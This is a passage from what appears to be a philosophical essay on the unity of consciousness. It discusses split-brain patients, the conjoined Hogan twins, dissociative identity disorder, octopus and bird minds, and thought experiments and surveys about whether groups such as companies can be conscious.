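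Two-stream theorists also have to explain how patients can drive and hold jobs. Part of the explanation is that eye movements give both hemispheres much the same view. But Bayne points out that the hemispheres' thoughts and intentions would still differ, and we might expect these differences to show in patients' behaviour.

Split-brain patients may have unusual problems in daily life more often than researchers used to think. One study followed six patients and found such problems in all of them. According to WashU's *Splitting the difference* (2018), one hand would interfere with the other while a patient was dressing, and indecision could make breakfast take hours. Schechter, writing about *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, says that this single observational study is too ambiguous to establish that there are two minds. But the study does weaken the argument that patients behave too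 normally to have two.

### One stream that switches sides

Bayne prefers the switch model, which he takes from the psychologist Jerre Levy. On this model, the patient has one stream of consciousness, which draws on one hemisphere and then the other as attention shifts. The patient might be conscious of "key" and a moment later of "ring". Since the two experiences never occur together, they don't make the patient's consciousness disunified at any one time.

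The main evidence comes from Levy's experiments with pictures that joined the left half of one image, such as a face, to the right half of another. When the halves called for different answers, patients gave only one on the vast majority of trials. Nothing in their words or expressions suggested that the other hemisphere disagreed. Asking for a different kind of response could change which half they noticed. Levy and colleagues at first concluded that each hemisphere had its own conscious perception. Levy later doubted this, because two perceivers should sometimes have objected to each other's answers.

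Bayne finds further support in studies of attention. In one, giving one hemisphere a demanding task made the other perform worse, as if both drew on a common supply of attention. Deep brain structures that seem important for consciousness also remain undivided, which could explain how a single stream moves between hemispheres.

It is hard to see why patients wouldn't notice the switches. When an experimenter shows each eye a different picture, people tend to see first one and then the other, and they normally notice the change. Split-brain patients rarely report anything similar. Bayne suggests that the operation might both cause the switches and damage the ability to notice them. He compares split-brain patients to patients with brain damage who imagined standing in the cathedral square in Milan and described only the buildings on their right. When they imagined facing the other way, they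 described the buildings they had left out, and showed no concern about the inconsistency. This makes his suggestion possible, but Bayne admits that he has no full answer.

The evidence about attention is also mixed. Hill points out that attending to one place on the left mainly reduces attention to nearby places on the left, and has little effect on the right. A single attentional system doesn't easily explain why patients search a display faster when it is divided between the two visual fields. Bayne could reply that some of the searching is unconscious, but the more he relies on this, the weaker those experiments become as evidence about consciousness.

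### Partial unity, layers and changing circumstances

On the partial unity model, the patient has one experience of fear, which is unified with seeing "key" and with seeing "ring", but the two visual experiences are not unified with each other. This explains why patients combine some kinds of information and not others, and it allows that the amount of unity could vary between the laboratory and ordinary life. The model's hardest problem is that partial unity may not be coherent. There is also no obvious observation that would distinguish one shared experience of fear from two matching ones.

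*A layered unity model of split-brain consciousness* (2025) combines unity with disunity in another way, by dividing experience into layers. On this model, the operation disrupts local layers but leaves more global ones unified, so the patient can experience both stimuli at once and together despite being unable to say whether they match. The argument relies partly on attentional abilities that survive the operation, so its strength depends heavily on whether attending to two things at once is enough for experiencing them together.

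In hybrid models, the number of streams of consciousness depends on the situation. Charles Marks and Tye, for example, hold that patients have one stream in ordinary life and two in demanding experiments. This explains both the strange results and the fairly normal behaviour, but it is hard to say what divides the stream, since the corpus callosum is absent in both settings. Bayne notes that difficult tasks do not normally split other people's consciousness.

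Hurley answered that factors outside the brain could stand in for the missing fibres. A patient's movements change what both hemispheres see and feel, and this feedback might unify their experiences. A brief flash on a screen leaves no time for this feedback. Downey (2017) defends a version of this view in *Split-brain syndrome and extended perceptual consciousness*. Critics, including Schechter and Bayne, reply that perception and action mark the boundary of a mind, so interaction through them cannot unify it.

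This disagreement matters for groups because two people dancing together also respond continuously to the effects of each other's movements. If feedback through the world can unify two hemispheres, we need to know why it doesn't unify the dancers. Hurley described the relevant loops as centred on a single organism, which would exclude the dancers, but a defender of group consciousness could fairly ask why the loops must centre on one organism.

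### Schechter's argument for two minds

The models describe how a patient's experiences are arranged, but we need a further argument to determine how many subjects have them. Schechter's argument, which Gottlieb and Fischer reconstruct in detail, goes roughly as follows.

1. People remain conscious after surgeons remove or disable one hemisphere.
2. Let R be the whole split-brain patient apart from the left hemisphere, and L the whole patient apart from the right hemisphere. Each closely resembles someone who has just lost a hemisphere.
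3. If one thing has what it takes to produce conscious experience, so does anything that is internally just like it. So R and L each have what it takes.
4. Mental states in one mind can affect each other directly, whereas states in different minds interact only through behaviour and perception.
5. After the operation, most direct interaction takes place within a hemisphere, and most interaction between hemispheres is indirect.
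6. So R and L are two minds, each with its own experiences.

R and L share the trunk, the limbs and the lower parts of the brain, and differ only in which hemisphere each includes.

As Schechter herself says, the first three steps don't show that there are two subjects. When both hemispheres are working, they might interact so closely that they support only one subject. Without the later steps, the argument might imply that everybody has at least two minds, because people without split brains also consist of two overlapping parts with one hemisphere each. Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, accepts a conclusion of this kind, arguing that if minds depend only on the internal physical properties of things like brains, a typical human brain hosts many minds at once. Schechter can resist this conclusion because the corpus callosum in an ordinary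 brain allows a great deal of direct interaction between the hemispheres.

Steps 4 and 5 don't fit together perfectly. If different minds can interact only indirectly, even a few direct connections between R and L would make them one mind. Some connections in the lower brain are intact, and they may well carry emotion and crude visual information directly. If two minds can have some direct connections, we need to know how many would make them one mind. In her summary of *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, Schechter claims only that direct interaction is "substantially confined" to each hemisphere. That seems a sensible way to describe the patients, but it makes the number of minds depend on a matter of degree.

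Under her criterion, the dispute over cross-cueing clearly matters to the count. Bodily cues, however fast, are indirect interaction, whereas signals through the brainstem would be direct and favour a single mind.

iCog's *Split brains and the compositional metaphysics of consciousness* suggests that we needn't choose. On this view, each hemisphere is conscious, and so is the whole brain, because of the consciousness of the hemispheres and the relations between them. The operation makes the whole less unified. There may be no further fact about whether it is really one thing or two, just as there may be none about whether to call it one brain or two. This avoids having to find a threshold, but it also gives up the idea that unity can deliver a single correct count.

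### Two minds in one person

Schechter's view is meant to solve a puzzle about three claims that many people find plausible: a split-brain patient has two minds, the patient is one person, and each person has exactly one mind. These can't all be true. Most philosophers reject one of the first two, but Schechter rejects the third.

Schechter counts one person because, on her account, being a person requires the kind of self-consciousness involved in dealing with other people, and R and L have it only as one. The speaking half of a patient shows no sign of recognising another thinker. The simplest explanation would be that there isn't one, which is awkward for Schechter. She argues instead that R and L both think of themselves as the whole human being, and that neither can distinguish itself from the other.

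If this is right, it gives little support to the idea that a court could be one person with nine minds, because each judge can easily distinguish their own thoughts and decisions from those of the other judges. A court might still count as a person for some other reason.

Schechter returned to the question of unity in *Action unity of consciousness*, a paper described in the University of Maryland's *Lizzie in Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* (2025). She notes that two kinds of behavioural dissociation first led people to suspect that split-brain patients had two streams of consciousness, and that one kind tends to become rarer and milder over time. Some neuroscientists have argued that information for controlling movement remains integrated between the hemispheres, so consciousness is still unified. Schechter replies that unity of this kind would be very different from what philosophers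 usually mean by unity. She proposes a new relation that might survive the surgery, and asks whether it is really a kind of conscious unity.

The unity test requires phenomenally unified experiences, and a split-brain patient could act as one without having them. The distinction between unified behaviour and unified experience is therefore useful whatever we conclude about split-brain patients. If unified behaviour were enough, a well-drilled rowing crew would come much too close to passing the test.

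### Birds and octopuses

Gottlieb and Fischer compare two strategies for finding out whether any animals normally contain more than one conscious subject. The duplication strategy generalises Schechter's argument. We find parts of the animal that are internally just like something we already know to be conscious. Then we look for failures of access unity between the experiences that depend on those parts, infer failures of phenomenal unity, and count subjects accordingly. The advantage is that we don't need a theory of what makes a mental state conscious.

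The mind-first strategy reverses the order. We decide what counts as a mind and how to tell one mind from another, count the minds, and only then ask which are conscious. This strategy applies to many more animals, but each step requires a controversial theory.

Only the second strategy could work for an octopus. An octopus arm isn't internally like anything we know to be conscious, so there is nothing to compare it with. The philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante argues that the arms may be separate minds because they control their own detailed movements and continue to do so when severed. Gottlieb and Fischer object that an arm's abilities after amputation don't show that it was a separate mind before. By the same reasoning, we would all have two minds now, because a surgeon could give us two by cutting the corpus callosum.

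Schechter's criterion works better here because it applies to intact animals, but it suggests that an octopus has a single mind. In one experiment, octopuses used what they saw to guide a single arm through a maze. Visual information is available only to the central brain, so the brain seems to influence the arm directly.

Even if an octopus's arms were minds, someone would still have to show that they were conscious. A severed arm pulls away from a pinprick, but people paralysed below a spinal injury also have withdrawal reflexes in legs they can't feel. Octopuses can learn that one of two things brings a reward and then learn the reverse, which some researchers treat as a sign of consciousness. Nobody has shown that a single arm can do this. Gottlieb and Fischer conclude that we have no evidence of conscious arms, though the mind-first strategy could in principle provide some.

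Birds look more like split-brain patients. They have two hemispheres and no corpus callosum, and Birch, Schnell and Clayton call them "natural split-brains". But to use the duplication strategy, we would need to know that a bird with only one working hemisphere was conscious, and we can't ask it. An animal without a corpus callosum can also have other connections between its hemispheres. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith points out that direct links between the hemispheres are sparse in many animals, especially reptiles and fish, but most of these animals still act as one. He thinks this supports the idea that feedback through movement can unify a mind. A more cautious conclusion is that sparse connections are weak evidence of two subjects in an animal whose brain developed with them.

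### The count and the unity test

The number of subjects in a split-brain patient depends on how the patient's experiences are arranged and on what a subject is. The column for persons follows Schechter.

| Model | Bundles of unified experiences | Minds | Organisms | Persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two streams | 2 | 2 (Schechter) | 1 | 1 |
| Switch | 1 at a time | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial unity | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
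| Hybrid | 1 in daily life, 2 in experiments | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |

For partial unity, the number of bundles depends on whether we count the largest fully unified sets or connected chains. Schechter counts minds by how their states interact, so we often can't tell the number of minds from the arrangement of experiences alone. Even if the switch model is correct, the hemispheres might interact mostly indirectly, so there could be two minds that take turns being conscious. Someone who holds that each person has exactly one mind would have to enter two in the last column wherever there are two minds.

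The Unity Thesis is compatible with the switch model on any account of what a subject is. It is compatible with the two-stream model if subjects are bundles of experiences, or minds as Schechter counts them, but not if they are organisms.

If subjects are persons, the answer depends on what it takes for a person to have an experience. On Schechter's view, R and L have their experiences in their own right, and the patient has them only because R and L do. A defender of the Unity Thesis could restrict it to whatever has experiences in its own right. That would protect the thesis, but it would then no longer apply to persons like the patient.

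The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that Bayne treats unity as part of the biological design of human beings, so a patient whose brain had been surgically altered would not be a counterexample to this thesis. Two streams of consciousness in such a patient would still refute his claim that there is no good reason to think any human being has ever had a divided consciousness.

Split-brain patients tell us much less about the sufficiency claim, which says that unified experiences belong to exactly one subject. To refute it, we would need unified experiences and an independent reason to attribute them to more than one subject. Split-brain surgery mainly gives us cases where experiences may not be unified. Experiences that depend on a single hemisphere do seem unified with each other, but we have no reason to think they belong to several subjects.

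The patients could still count against the claim indirectly. If Pinto's group were right that a patient has one unified consciousness, and Schechter were right that the hemispheres interact too indirectly to form one mind, then unified experiences would belong to two minds. Both would be hard to establish, because evidence that the hemispheres interact so indirectly is also evidence that the experiences are not unified. The patients could also count against the claim if R and L shared a single experience of fear that was unified with the rest of what each experienced, but anyone who accepted exclusivity would count two experiences of fear.

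Gottlieb and Fischer mention a similar possibility for the octopus. The ring of nerve tissue that connects its arms might unify their experiences while each arm remained a separate subject. The mind-first strategy allows this because it does not use phenomenal unity to count minds. Without evidence that the arms have experiences, however, this is only a possibility.

We can already count the members of a group such as a court as separate organisms, minds and persons, but we lack evidence that one member's experiences are ever unified with another's. Dividing one person's brain can't provide that evidence. A more direct test of the sufficiency claim would need two people whose brains were joined.

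## Case reports of conjoined twins and dissociative identity disorder

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, sisters from British Columbia born in October 2006, are the nearest known case. They have fused skulls and apparently connected brains. Most of what we know about them comes from journalists, film-makers and their family, so the quality of the evidence matters.

### The Hogan twins

Each twin has her own limbs and organs, but they share many blood vessels beneath the scalp, according to Vancouver Magazine's *What does the future hold for the Twins Who Share a Brain?* (2011). They are unusual even among twins joined at the head because a bridge of tissue connects their otherwise separate brains. Their neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, called it a "thalamic bridge" because he believed it linked one girl's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus relays signals from every sense except smell, so a signal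 from one girl's body might be able to cross into her sister's brain.

*Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (Dominus, 2011) describes five days with the family when the twins were four. One evening Krista gulped juice through a straw. Tatiana, who wasn't looking at her, put a hand just below her own breastbone and said "Whoa!" Then Tatiana drank, and Krista reacted the same way. When Dominus tickled Tatiana's foot, which Krista couldn't see, Krista said "Now do me."

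The twins' mother says that Tatiana can see through both of Krista's eyes and Krista through one of Tatiana's. Two Canadian documentaries, from 2014 and 2017, show each girl saying where someone is touching the other. The earlier film reports a brain scan suggesting that Tatiana's brain handles signals from Krista's right arm, and Krista's brain handles signals from Tatiana's left leg. In the later film, the twins say they talk to each other in their heads.

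They also differ in ways that make it natural to think of them as two people. Their mother told Dominus that Tatiana was more light-hearted and Krista "more of the bully". The Maclean's profile *God made it so they would never have to be alone* (2015) adds that Krista is physically stronger and Tatiana intellectually dominant. Krista likes pickles, and Tatiana almost gags when Krista eats one. They sometimes pinch each other, and one can sleep while the other is awake. But what they say sometimes blurs the boundary between them. While each was drawing on her own piece of paper, Krista said "I have two pieces of paper", and both girls agreed.

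The connection may also vary. When Tatiana had a severe seizure in 2015, Krista said she couldn't feel her sister and thought she had died. Their mother told Maclean's that the twins' silent communication came and went afterwards, though they could still see through each other's eyes.

### How good the evidence is

The medical evidence is the strongest, but it is limited. At Dominus's request, several neuroscientists looked at one of the hundreds of scans. They were reluctant to confirm the exact anatomy, though many thought the brains were probably connected. When the girls were two, Douglas Cochrane covered Krista's eyes, glued electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light at Tatiana. The electrodes recorded a strong response from the back of Krista's head, over the area that processes images. The test also worked when he swapped the girls' roles.

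He never published the results. Scalp electrodes are poor at locating brain activity, and with two joined heads they might even pick up some activity from the wrong brain. If the response did come from Krista's visual cortex, it would be good evidence that information crosses the bridge, but it would not show that she saw a flash, because a brain can respond to a light without the person being conscious of it.

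The films and Dominus's observations are the next strongest evidence. They record particular incidents, which other people can check, but nobody controlled what the twins could hear, or feel through movements of their joined heads. Film-makers also choose the most striking moments. The family's memories are weaker evidence, particularly about silent conversation. Mind Hacks' *Best of both worlds* (2010) points out that parents often swear their child has special abilities that disappear in formal tests.

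Careful readers of this material disagree about basic facts. In *A case of shared consciousness* (2020), the philosopher Tom Cochrane (not the neurosurgeon) reports that Tatiana likes ketchup and Krista objects to it, but Dominus and Maclean's both report the reverse. Cochrane also thinks a headache in the 2017 film began with Tatiana. In *Shared consciousness and asymmetry*, Kang (2022) argues that it was probably Krista's, because the voice that says "My sister has a headache" also says "Don't touch my sister" just after their grandfather touches Krista.

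Kang found that there had still been no controlled studies of the twins by 2022, partly because the family has protected them. Their step-grandfather told Dominus that he would allow tests for the girls' health but not experiments. Tom Cochrane suggests a simple but useful test in which the twins agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it at the same moment. It would be hard for them to do this repeatedly by nudging each other.

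### Three readings of a sensation both twins report

Suppose Krista bumps her arm and both twins say they feel a pain in it. If their reports are accurate, we can understand them in at least three ways.

Krista and Tatiana might have two similar experiences. A signal could divide at the thalamus and produce a separate pain in each twin, or Krista's pain could cause a matching one in Tatiana. Alternatively, they might have a single pain that belongs to both of them, which would be experience-sharing. The remaining possibility is that a single pain belongs only to Krista, but Tatiana is aware of it in the way that people are normally aware only of their own experiences.

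The twins' own descriptions can't settle whether they share an experience. Their descriptions could match because they have two separate experiences that are exactly alike. They could also differ when the twins share a pain, since one twin might pay more attention to it or mind it more. Kang adds that nothing the twins say suggests that an experience feels different when both of them have it.

Brain recordings would be more useful. If the relevant activity clearly came later in one brain than in the other, that would favour two experiences. Simultaneous activity would fit either one experience or two. Tom Cochrane also imagines both twins reporting movement when only one of them has activity in the brain area that processes visual motion. This would suggest a single experience, but not decisively, because that area might interact separately with the rest of each brain and so help to produce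 two experiences.

In principle, researchers could try to change how the pain feels to Krista without changing how it feels to Tatiana. If they succeeded, that would show there are two pains. But they would have to be sure they had changed the pain itself, not Krista's attention to it or her ability to describe it. Nobody can control experience that precisely, and the procedure would be far too invasive.

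It would be hard to tell from any of these observations whether the twins share a pain or the pain is Krista's and Tatiana can also feel it. In both cases there is one pain and both twins feel it, so the difference is in what it takes for an experience to be someone's own.

### Cochrane's argument for sharing

Since observation can't settle the question directly, Cochrane argues from a general claim about where the brain produces experiences.

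1. There is no single place in the brain where everything becomes conscious. Damaging particular areas removes particular aspects of experience, and stimulating particular areas can produce them.
2. So each aspect of an experience is located where the brain processes it, and later areas do not normally make another copy.
3. Some important processing of pain happens in the thalamus or before signals reach it.
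4. When Tatiana feels a pain in Krista's arm, she is using processing of this kind that has taken place in Krista's brain.
5. So at least part of the pain is a single experience that both twins have.

He chooses pain partly because the twins seem to feel it together automatically, whereas each has to "tune in" to see what the other sees.

One objection is that activity in the thalamus may not be conscious by itself. Many theories hold that information becomes conscious only when it interacts with other parts of the brain, and most of those parts are separate in the twins. Cochrane replies by distinguishing the location of an experience's content from the process that makes it conscious. Similarly, French and Japanese critics might separately make a painting famous in their own countries, but there would still be only one painting.

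Someone could also use this comparison to resist the argument. A single painting's fame in France is separate from its fame in Japan, and an experience might be more like the fame than the painting. Schwitzgebel and Nelson discuss a theory of Daniel Dennett's that treats consciousness almost literally as fame, so that a process is conscious to the extent that it influences other processes in the brain. Cochrane would answer that how a pain feels depends on its content and not on what the rest of the brain does with it. That is plausible if thalamic activity already has a feel that later processing merely makes available, but whether it does is one of the main points on which theories of consciousness disagree.

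I also doubt that Tom Cochrane's case against copying applies to the twins. He argues that it would be wasteful for a brain to copy content from one area to another, and that evolution tends to reuse what is already there. This is reasonable for one brain, but the twins have two, each with its own sensory areas. According to the neurosurgeon, visual signals divide at the thalamus and travel to each girl's visual cortex, reaching the second girl perhaps milliseconds later. That would probably produce two visual experiences. Cochrane accepts that aspects of experience that depend on later processing may differ between the twins, so his argument is strongest for whatever the thalamus contributes.

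The twins' reports suggest that they may share only part of a pain. Tatiana once fell on her bottom while sledging, and Krista later said that she had felt the fall but it hadn't hurt. Perhaps the sensation crossed the bridge between their brains without its unpleasantness.

Cochrane also has to explain how a sensation could be the same for both twins when they are experiencing different things alongside it. Roelofs responded to this kind of problem by arguing that a sensation can be affected by experiences that only one of its subjects has. Cochrane holds instead that a shared sensation keeps its own character. If the twins shared the experience of hearing the note D, one might hear it as part of a major third and the other as part of a minor third, but each could still pick out the same D. This works well for notes but is harder to apply to cases like colour illusions, where a patch looks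 lighter or darker depending on its surroundings, and Cochrane admits he is less sure about those.

### What each twin would know

Kang argues that even if Cochrane is right that the twins share a pain, Tatiana can't know about Krista's pain in exactly the way Krista does.

When Tatiana feels the pain, she is immediately justified in believing "I am in pain", meaning that her justification doesn't depend on any other belief. To be justified in believing "Krista is in pain", she also needs a background belief, such as the belief that when one of them feels a pain in some part of the body, the other normally does too. If she learned that this link had broken, she would no longer be justified in thinking that Krista was in pain, but she would still be justified in thinking that she herself was. The same applies to Krista's beliefs about herself and Tatiana.

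If conjoined twins shared a pain, each would know directly that she had it, but not that her sister had it too. This is a better answer to the worry that sharing would destroy privacy than saying that only overlapping subjects can share. It also explains why asking the twins is of little use, since even a twin who was right that her sister had a pain would need further evidence that it was the same pain and not a similar one.

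### Feeling an experience that is not one's own

*Introspective Misidentification* (Langland-Hassan 2015) gives a reason to doubt that the twins share experiences even if there is only one experience between them. The paper predates Cochrane's, so it isn't a reply to him, and it claims only that the situation it describes is possible.

Suppose Tatiana is looking at a toy pony while Krista's eyes are closed. Tatiana's visual cortex produces an experience of the pony, and the bridge lets Krista's brain introspect that experience directly. On many theories, introspecting an experience is a separate process from having it, so the two could happen in different brains. Krista might then think "I am having an experience of a pony" and be wrong only because the experience was Tatiana's.

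One could object that an experience becomes Krista's as soon as she introspects it. Langland-Hassan calls this principle "Midas Touch", because introspection would turn someone else's experience into one's own. But we all have mental states that we can't introspect, so a state must be able to belong to us in some other way, such as by occurring in our brain and affecting our other mental states. Tatiana's experience of the pony occurs in Tatiana's brain. It might also be part of Krista's mind if it were closely connected with her other mental states, but that would require reliable access over time. If the bridge worked only now and then, Krista could introspect the experience without its becoming hers.

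The strobe test counts slightly against this as a description of the twins' actual vision, since a response from Krista's own visual cortex would suggest that she has her own visual experience. A more general difficulty is that Langland-Hassan thinks the experience would contribute in the normal way to what it was like to be Krista. The same would apply to pain, so Krista could feel a pain that wasn't hers, and other people would have a duty to her to stop it. But if a pain hurts Krista and gives us a reason to help her, it seems to me to be hers in every way that matters for counting subjects of experience, even if another person's brain produces it.

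### Applying the unity test to the twins

If the twins have two similar experiences, they pose no problem for the unity test. Each twin's pain is unified only with her own other experiences, so there are two subjects. The bridge is then a very fast and intimate way of passing information between them.

A shared pain, by contrast, would be unified with both Krista's view of the room and Tatiana's view in another direction, but those two views need not be unified with each other. This would be a real case of partial unity, so it would refute the test, whether we counted one subject or two.

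If the twins Krista and Tatiana shared a headache and the feeling of a touch on Tatiana's foot at the same time, the two experiences would be unified with each other, and both would belong to each twin. The unity of these experiences would therefore not pick out exactly one subject, whatever else each twin was experiencing.

This would be the closest real case of its kind because, even without the unity test, we have much clearer reasons to count two subjects than we do with split-brain patients. Each twin has a nearly complete brain, her own preferences and some limbs that only she can move.

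If Krista and Tatiana shared a pain, that would not show that the pair was a subject. Roelofs concluded that Anna and Ben together were a subject because nobody else could have both of the experiences that the implants unified. Krista would have the pain together with her view of the room, and Tatiana would have it together with hers, so no third subject would be needed.

On Langland-Hassan's reading, the result depends on what we mean by a subject. If Krista feels Tatiana's pain while her own feet are cold, there is something it is like for her to feel both, so the pain and the coldness are phenomenally unified. The unity test would therefore assign the pain to Krista as well. If subjects are minds and the pain occurs only in Tatiana's mind, the unified experiences belong to different subjects, and the sufficiency claim is false. If a subject is whatever has an experience, and feeling a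 pain is a way of having it, the twins share the pain. The test would be safe only if Krista knew about the pain without feeling it, but she said "I can feel that" when a neurologist touched Tatiana's foot, which suggests otherwise.

### Dissociative identity disorder

Cochrane also considers whether the twins might share one unified consciousness. He thinks this is unlikely, because each believes she can do things that the other can't. But he accepts that different personalities and quarrels don't rule it out, since people with dissociative identity disorder may have several personalities but only one stream of experience.

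In dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, a single human being shows several identities, known as alters, which differ partly in what they can remember. The philosopher David Rosenthal treats alters as distinct owners of experiences, and has suggested that one could be aware of another's pain and mistake it for its own. Langland-Hassan cites against this view 2011 guidelines from the International Society for the Study of Trauma and Dissociation, which describe the patient as "a single person who experiences him or herself as having separate alternate identities". If each alter were a person, successful treatment that reduced the number of alters would end someone's existence.

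The guidelines are good evidence of how clinicians think about their patients, but not of how many streams of experience a patient has. If Schechter is right about split-brain patients, one person can have two minds. Langland-Hassan's other objection is more helpful. The alters share a brain, so we need to know what would make a pain belong to one and not the other. Rosenthal answers that the pain must be suitably integrated with the states characteristic of one alter. If a little integration is enough, an alter that can introspect the other's pain will own it too, but if a lot is necessary, many of our dim memories and suppressed desires won't belong to us.

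Separate identities are weak evidence of separate streams of consciousness because they differ mostly in memory, character and self-description. If one identity can't remember what happened while another was in control, there is a break between experiences at different times. But the unity test applies to experiences at the same time, and the patient's experiences at each moment may all have been unified.

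Two identities might also seem to be present at once. For example, a patient might feel anger while looking around a room and say that the anger belongs to somebody else. This would be a failure of the unity of self-consciousness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as consciousness of oneself as the single subject of many conscious states. The patient's experience could still be phenomenally unified, since there could be something it was like for them to feel the anger and see the room together. They may be disowning the anger because they feel it.

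Langland-Hassan mentions a stroke patient, F.B., who denied that her hand was her own and said that the sensations she felt in it were her niece's. Her case, which raises no question of several identities, shows that someone can be wrong about whose sensations she feels while her consciousness remains unified. Her mistake gives us no reason to think that she felt those sensations in a separate stream from everything else.

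None of this proves that people with dissociative identity disorder always have unified experiences. To show that they sometimes don't, researchers would need evidence that two identities were conscious at the same time and each had experiences the other lacked. They might show a patient two pictures at once and find that each identity could consistently describe only one. Even then, they would have to rule out the possibility that the patient had seen both pictures together and later remembered them separately.

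## Thought experiments and surveys about group consciousness

Unlike the Hogan twins, the members of a company have no tissue joining their brains, and many people find it absurd that a company could feel anything. Two thought experiments, one by William James and one by Ned Block, have done a lot to make the idea seem absurd. Since 2008, researchers have also used questionnaires to study how ordinary people describe the mental lives of companies.

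### James's twelve men

In 1890, James asked his readers to imagine twelve men, each of whom knows only one word of a twelve-word sentence. Whether the men stand in a row or huddle together, and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody will be conscious of the whole sentence. James was arguing against the theory that a mind is a collection of tiny feelings.

The example assumes that nothing connects the men's thoughts, and on that assumption James's verdict is hard to dispute. Having the men call out their words in order would make little difference. Each man might then think the whole sentence, but no thought of it would belong to the twelve together.

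James might be showing that experiences cannot combine, or that subjects cannot. Roelofs explains in *Combining Minds* why these claims differ. A person's visual experience plausibly contains experiences of particular colours and shapes, but nobody supposes that a smaller subject inside the person sees only the colours. So experiences might combine even if subjects cannot.

James's example of the twelve men is poor evidence that experiences cannot combine. When one person thinks all twelve words together, the thoughts of the separate words seem to be parts of that person's consciousness. James would say that the thought of the sentence replaces them, as he said about the letters of the alphabet, but the example gives no reason to agree. The twelve men's thoughts are not phenomenally unified, so the example shows only that experiences don't combine just by occurring at the same time.

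James's example of the men seems better suited to showing that subjects cannot combine, because each thought belongs to a different man and no further subject seems to have them all. Kant had similarly claimed that representations divided among different beings "never constitute a whole thought". Roelofs replies that they could if the beings' experiences were phenomenally unified, as in the example of Anna and Ben. James's example doesn't test this reply, because his men's thoughts are not phenomenally unified.

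### Block's nation

Block's 1978 example challenges functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the view that something is a mental state of a certain type because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system consists of. Block imagined that the people of China, then about a billion, agreed to run an artificial body by radio for an hour. Each person does a small part of a brain's work by sending a particular signal when particular signals arrive. If together they copy the organisation of the brain of somebody in pain, functionalism seems to imply that the whole system is in pain. Block thought this very doubtful.

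The example assumes that people with radios could copy everything about a brain that matters to a functionalist. It also assumes that we are reacting to the system's lack of experience, and not just to how strange it is.

James's twelve men and Block's nation test different claims about groups. For the men to be conscious of the sentence together, their individual experiences would have to combine. If the nation were in pain, the pain would be an experience of the group, and no citizen would have to feel it. Someone could therefore agree with James about the men and still think the nation would be in pain.

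Block's example also leaves open the possibility that some groups are conscious. If he is right, the functional organisation of a conscious brain is not enough for consciousness. A group might have whatever else is necessary, though Block gives us no reason to expect it.

### Whether people secretly believe that minds are simple

David Barnett proposed in 2008 that reactions to cases like Block's come from a hidden belief that a conscious being must be simple, meaning it has no parts. According to Roelofs, Barnett applied this to Block's example and to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language.

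Barnett argues by elimination that a pair of people seems incapable of experience because it is composite. It seems absurd that the pair could itself be conscious, and it seems no less absurd if we add more people, replace them with other things, or arrange them differently.

Changing one feature at a time does not rule out combinations of features, which weakens this argument. Enough parts of the right kind in the right arrangement would make a living brain, which most people do think is conscious. Barnett could reply that they are really thinking of a simple mind attached to the brain. But he could give the same reply about any composite thing that seemed conscious to people, which makes the proposal very hard to test.

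Roelofs calls the resistance to composite minds the "Anti-Combination" intuition, and finds it in philosophers from Plotinus and Descartes to the present. He thinks it is false but too influential to dismiss without a careful reply. *Combining Minds* distinguishes three claims that people might have in mind:

- Experiential Simplicity: a conscious subject cannot have parts.
- Anti-Nesting: a conscious subject cannot have parts that are themselves conscious subjects.
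- Anti-Combination: what a subject experiences cannot be explained by what its parts experience and how they are related.

Each claim implies the ones below it. Experiential Simplicity rules out a conscious court, but also a conscious brain. Anti-Nesting allows brains to be conscious as long as none of their parts are, but rules out any conscious group with conscious members. Anti-Combination allows a court to be conscious if the judges' experiences don't explain the court's. Block's nation could be in pain without violating Anti-Combination, because a functionalist would explain its pain by the signals the citizens send and not by what it is like to be them.

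If Barnett is right about where our reactions come from, materialists who think brains are conscious can't consistently rely on those reactions to reject a conscious nation, because Experiential Simplicity counts equally against conscious brains. These materialists would need to show that the reaction comes from Anti-Nesting instead, and then defend Anti-Nesting.

Block himself described a case that makes Anti-Nesting doubtful. A traveller reaches a region of space where tiny intelligent creatures pilot ships that behave exactly like the particles of ordinary matter. As the traveller eats and breathes there, these ships gradually replace the particles of the traveller's body. Block thought the traveller would remain conscious, and most people would probably agree. So people seem to accept that some minds could contain other minds.

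A simpler explanation may also be available. Adleberg (2013) proposes in *The Thought Experiments Are Rigged* that understanding a thing as a mechanism inhibits us from understanding it as a mind. Block's example draws our attention to people passing signals, whereas we normally think about a friend without thinking of their brain cells.

### Surveys about a company's feelings

List cites several philosophers who think that groups can have beliefs and intentions but no experiences. Knobe and Prinz (2008) found that ordinary people seem to think so too. They asked people to rate ten sentences about an invented company, Acme Corporation, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five were about states such as intending to release a product, and five about experiences such as joy or pain.

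In *How to Study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, Sytsma and Machery (2009) repeated this study with 51 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Another 22 rated sentences about things the company did, some of which only an individual could do. The table gives the range of average ratings for each kind of sentence.

| Sentences about the company | Knobe and Prinz | Sytsma and Machery |
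|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, intentions and similar states | 5.2–6.6 | 5.6–6.5 |
| Experiences | 2.1–4.7 | 1.6–4.0 |
| Things companies do, such as suing | – | 6.2–6.7 |
| Things individuals do, such as eating a burrito | – | 1.2–2.0 |

In another experiment, Knobe and Prinz varied the wording. "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" got an average rating of 6.1, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" got only 2.8. For being upset, the averages were 5.3 without the word "feeling" and 1.9 with it. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people have an idea of phenomenal consciousness and don't apply it to companies.

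Knobe and Prinz also asked whether a chair that a sorceress had given a mind could feel happy or sad. The average answer was 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for the company. A chair is not much like a human body, so they suggested that people might object specifically to agents composed of other agents. This would fit Anti-Nesting better than Experiential Simplicity, since a chair has parts too.

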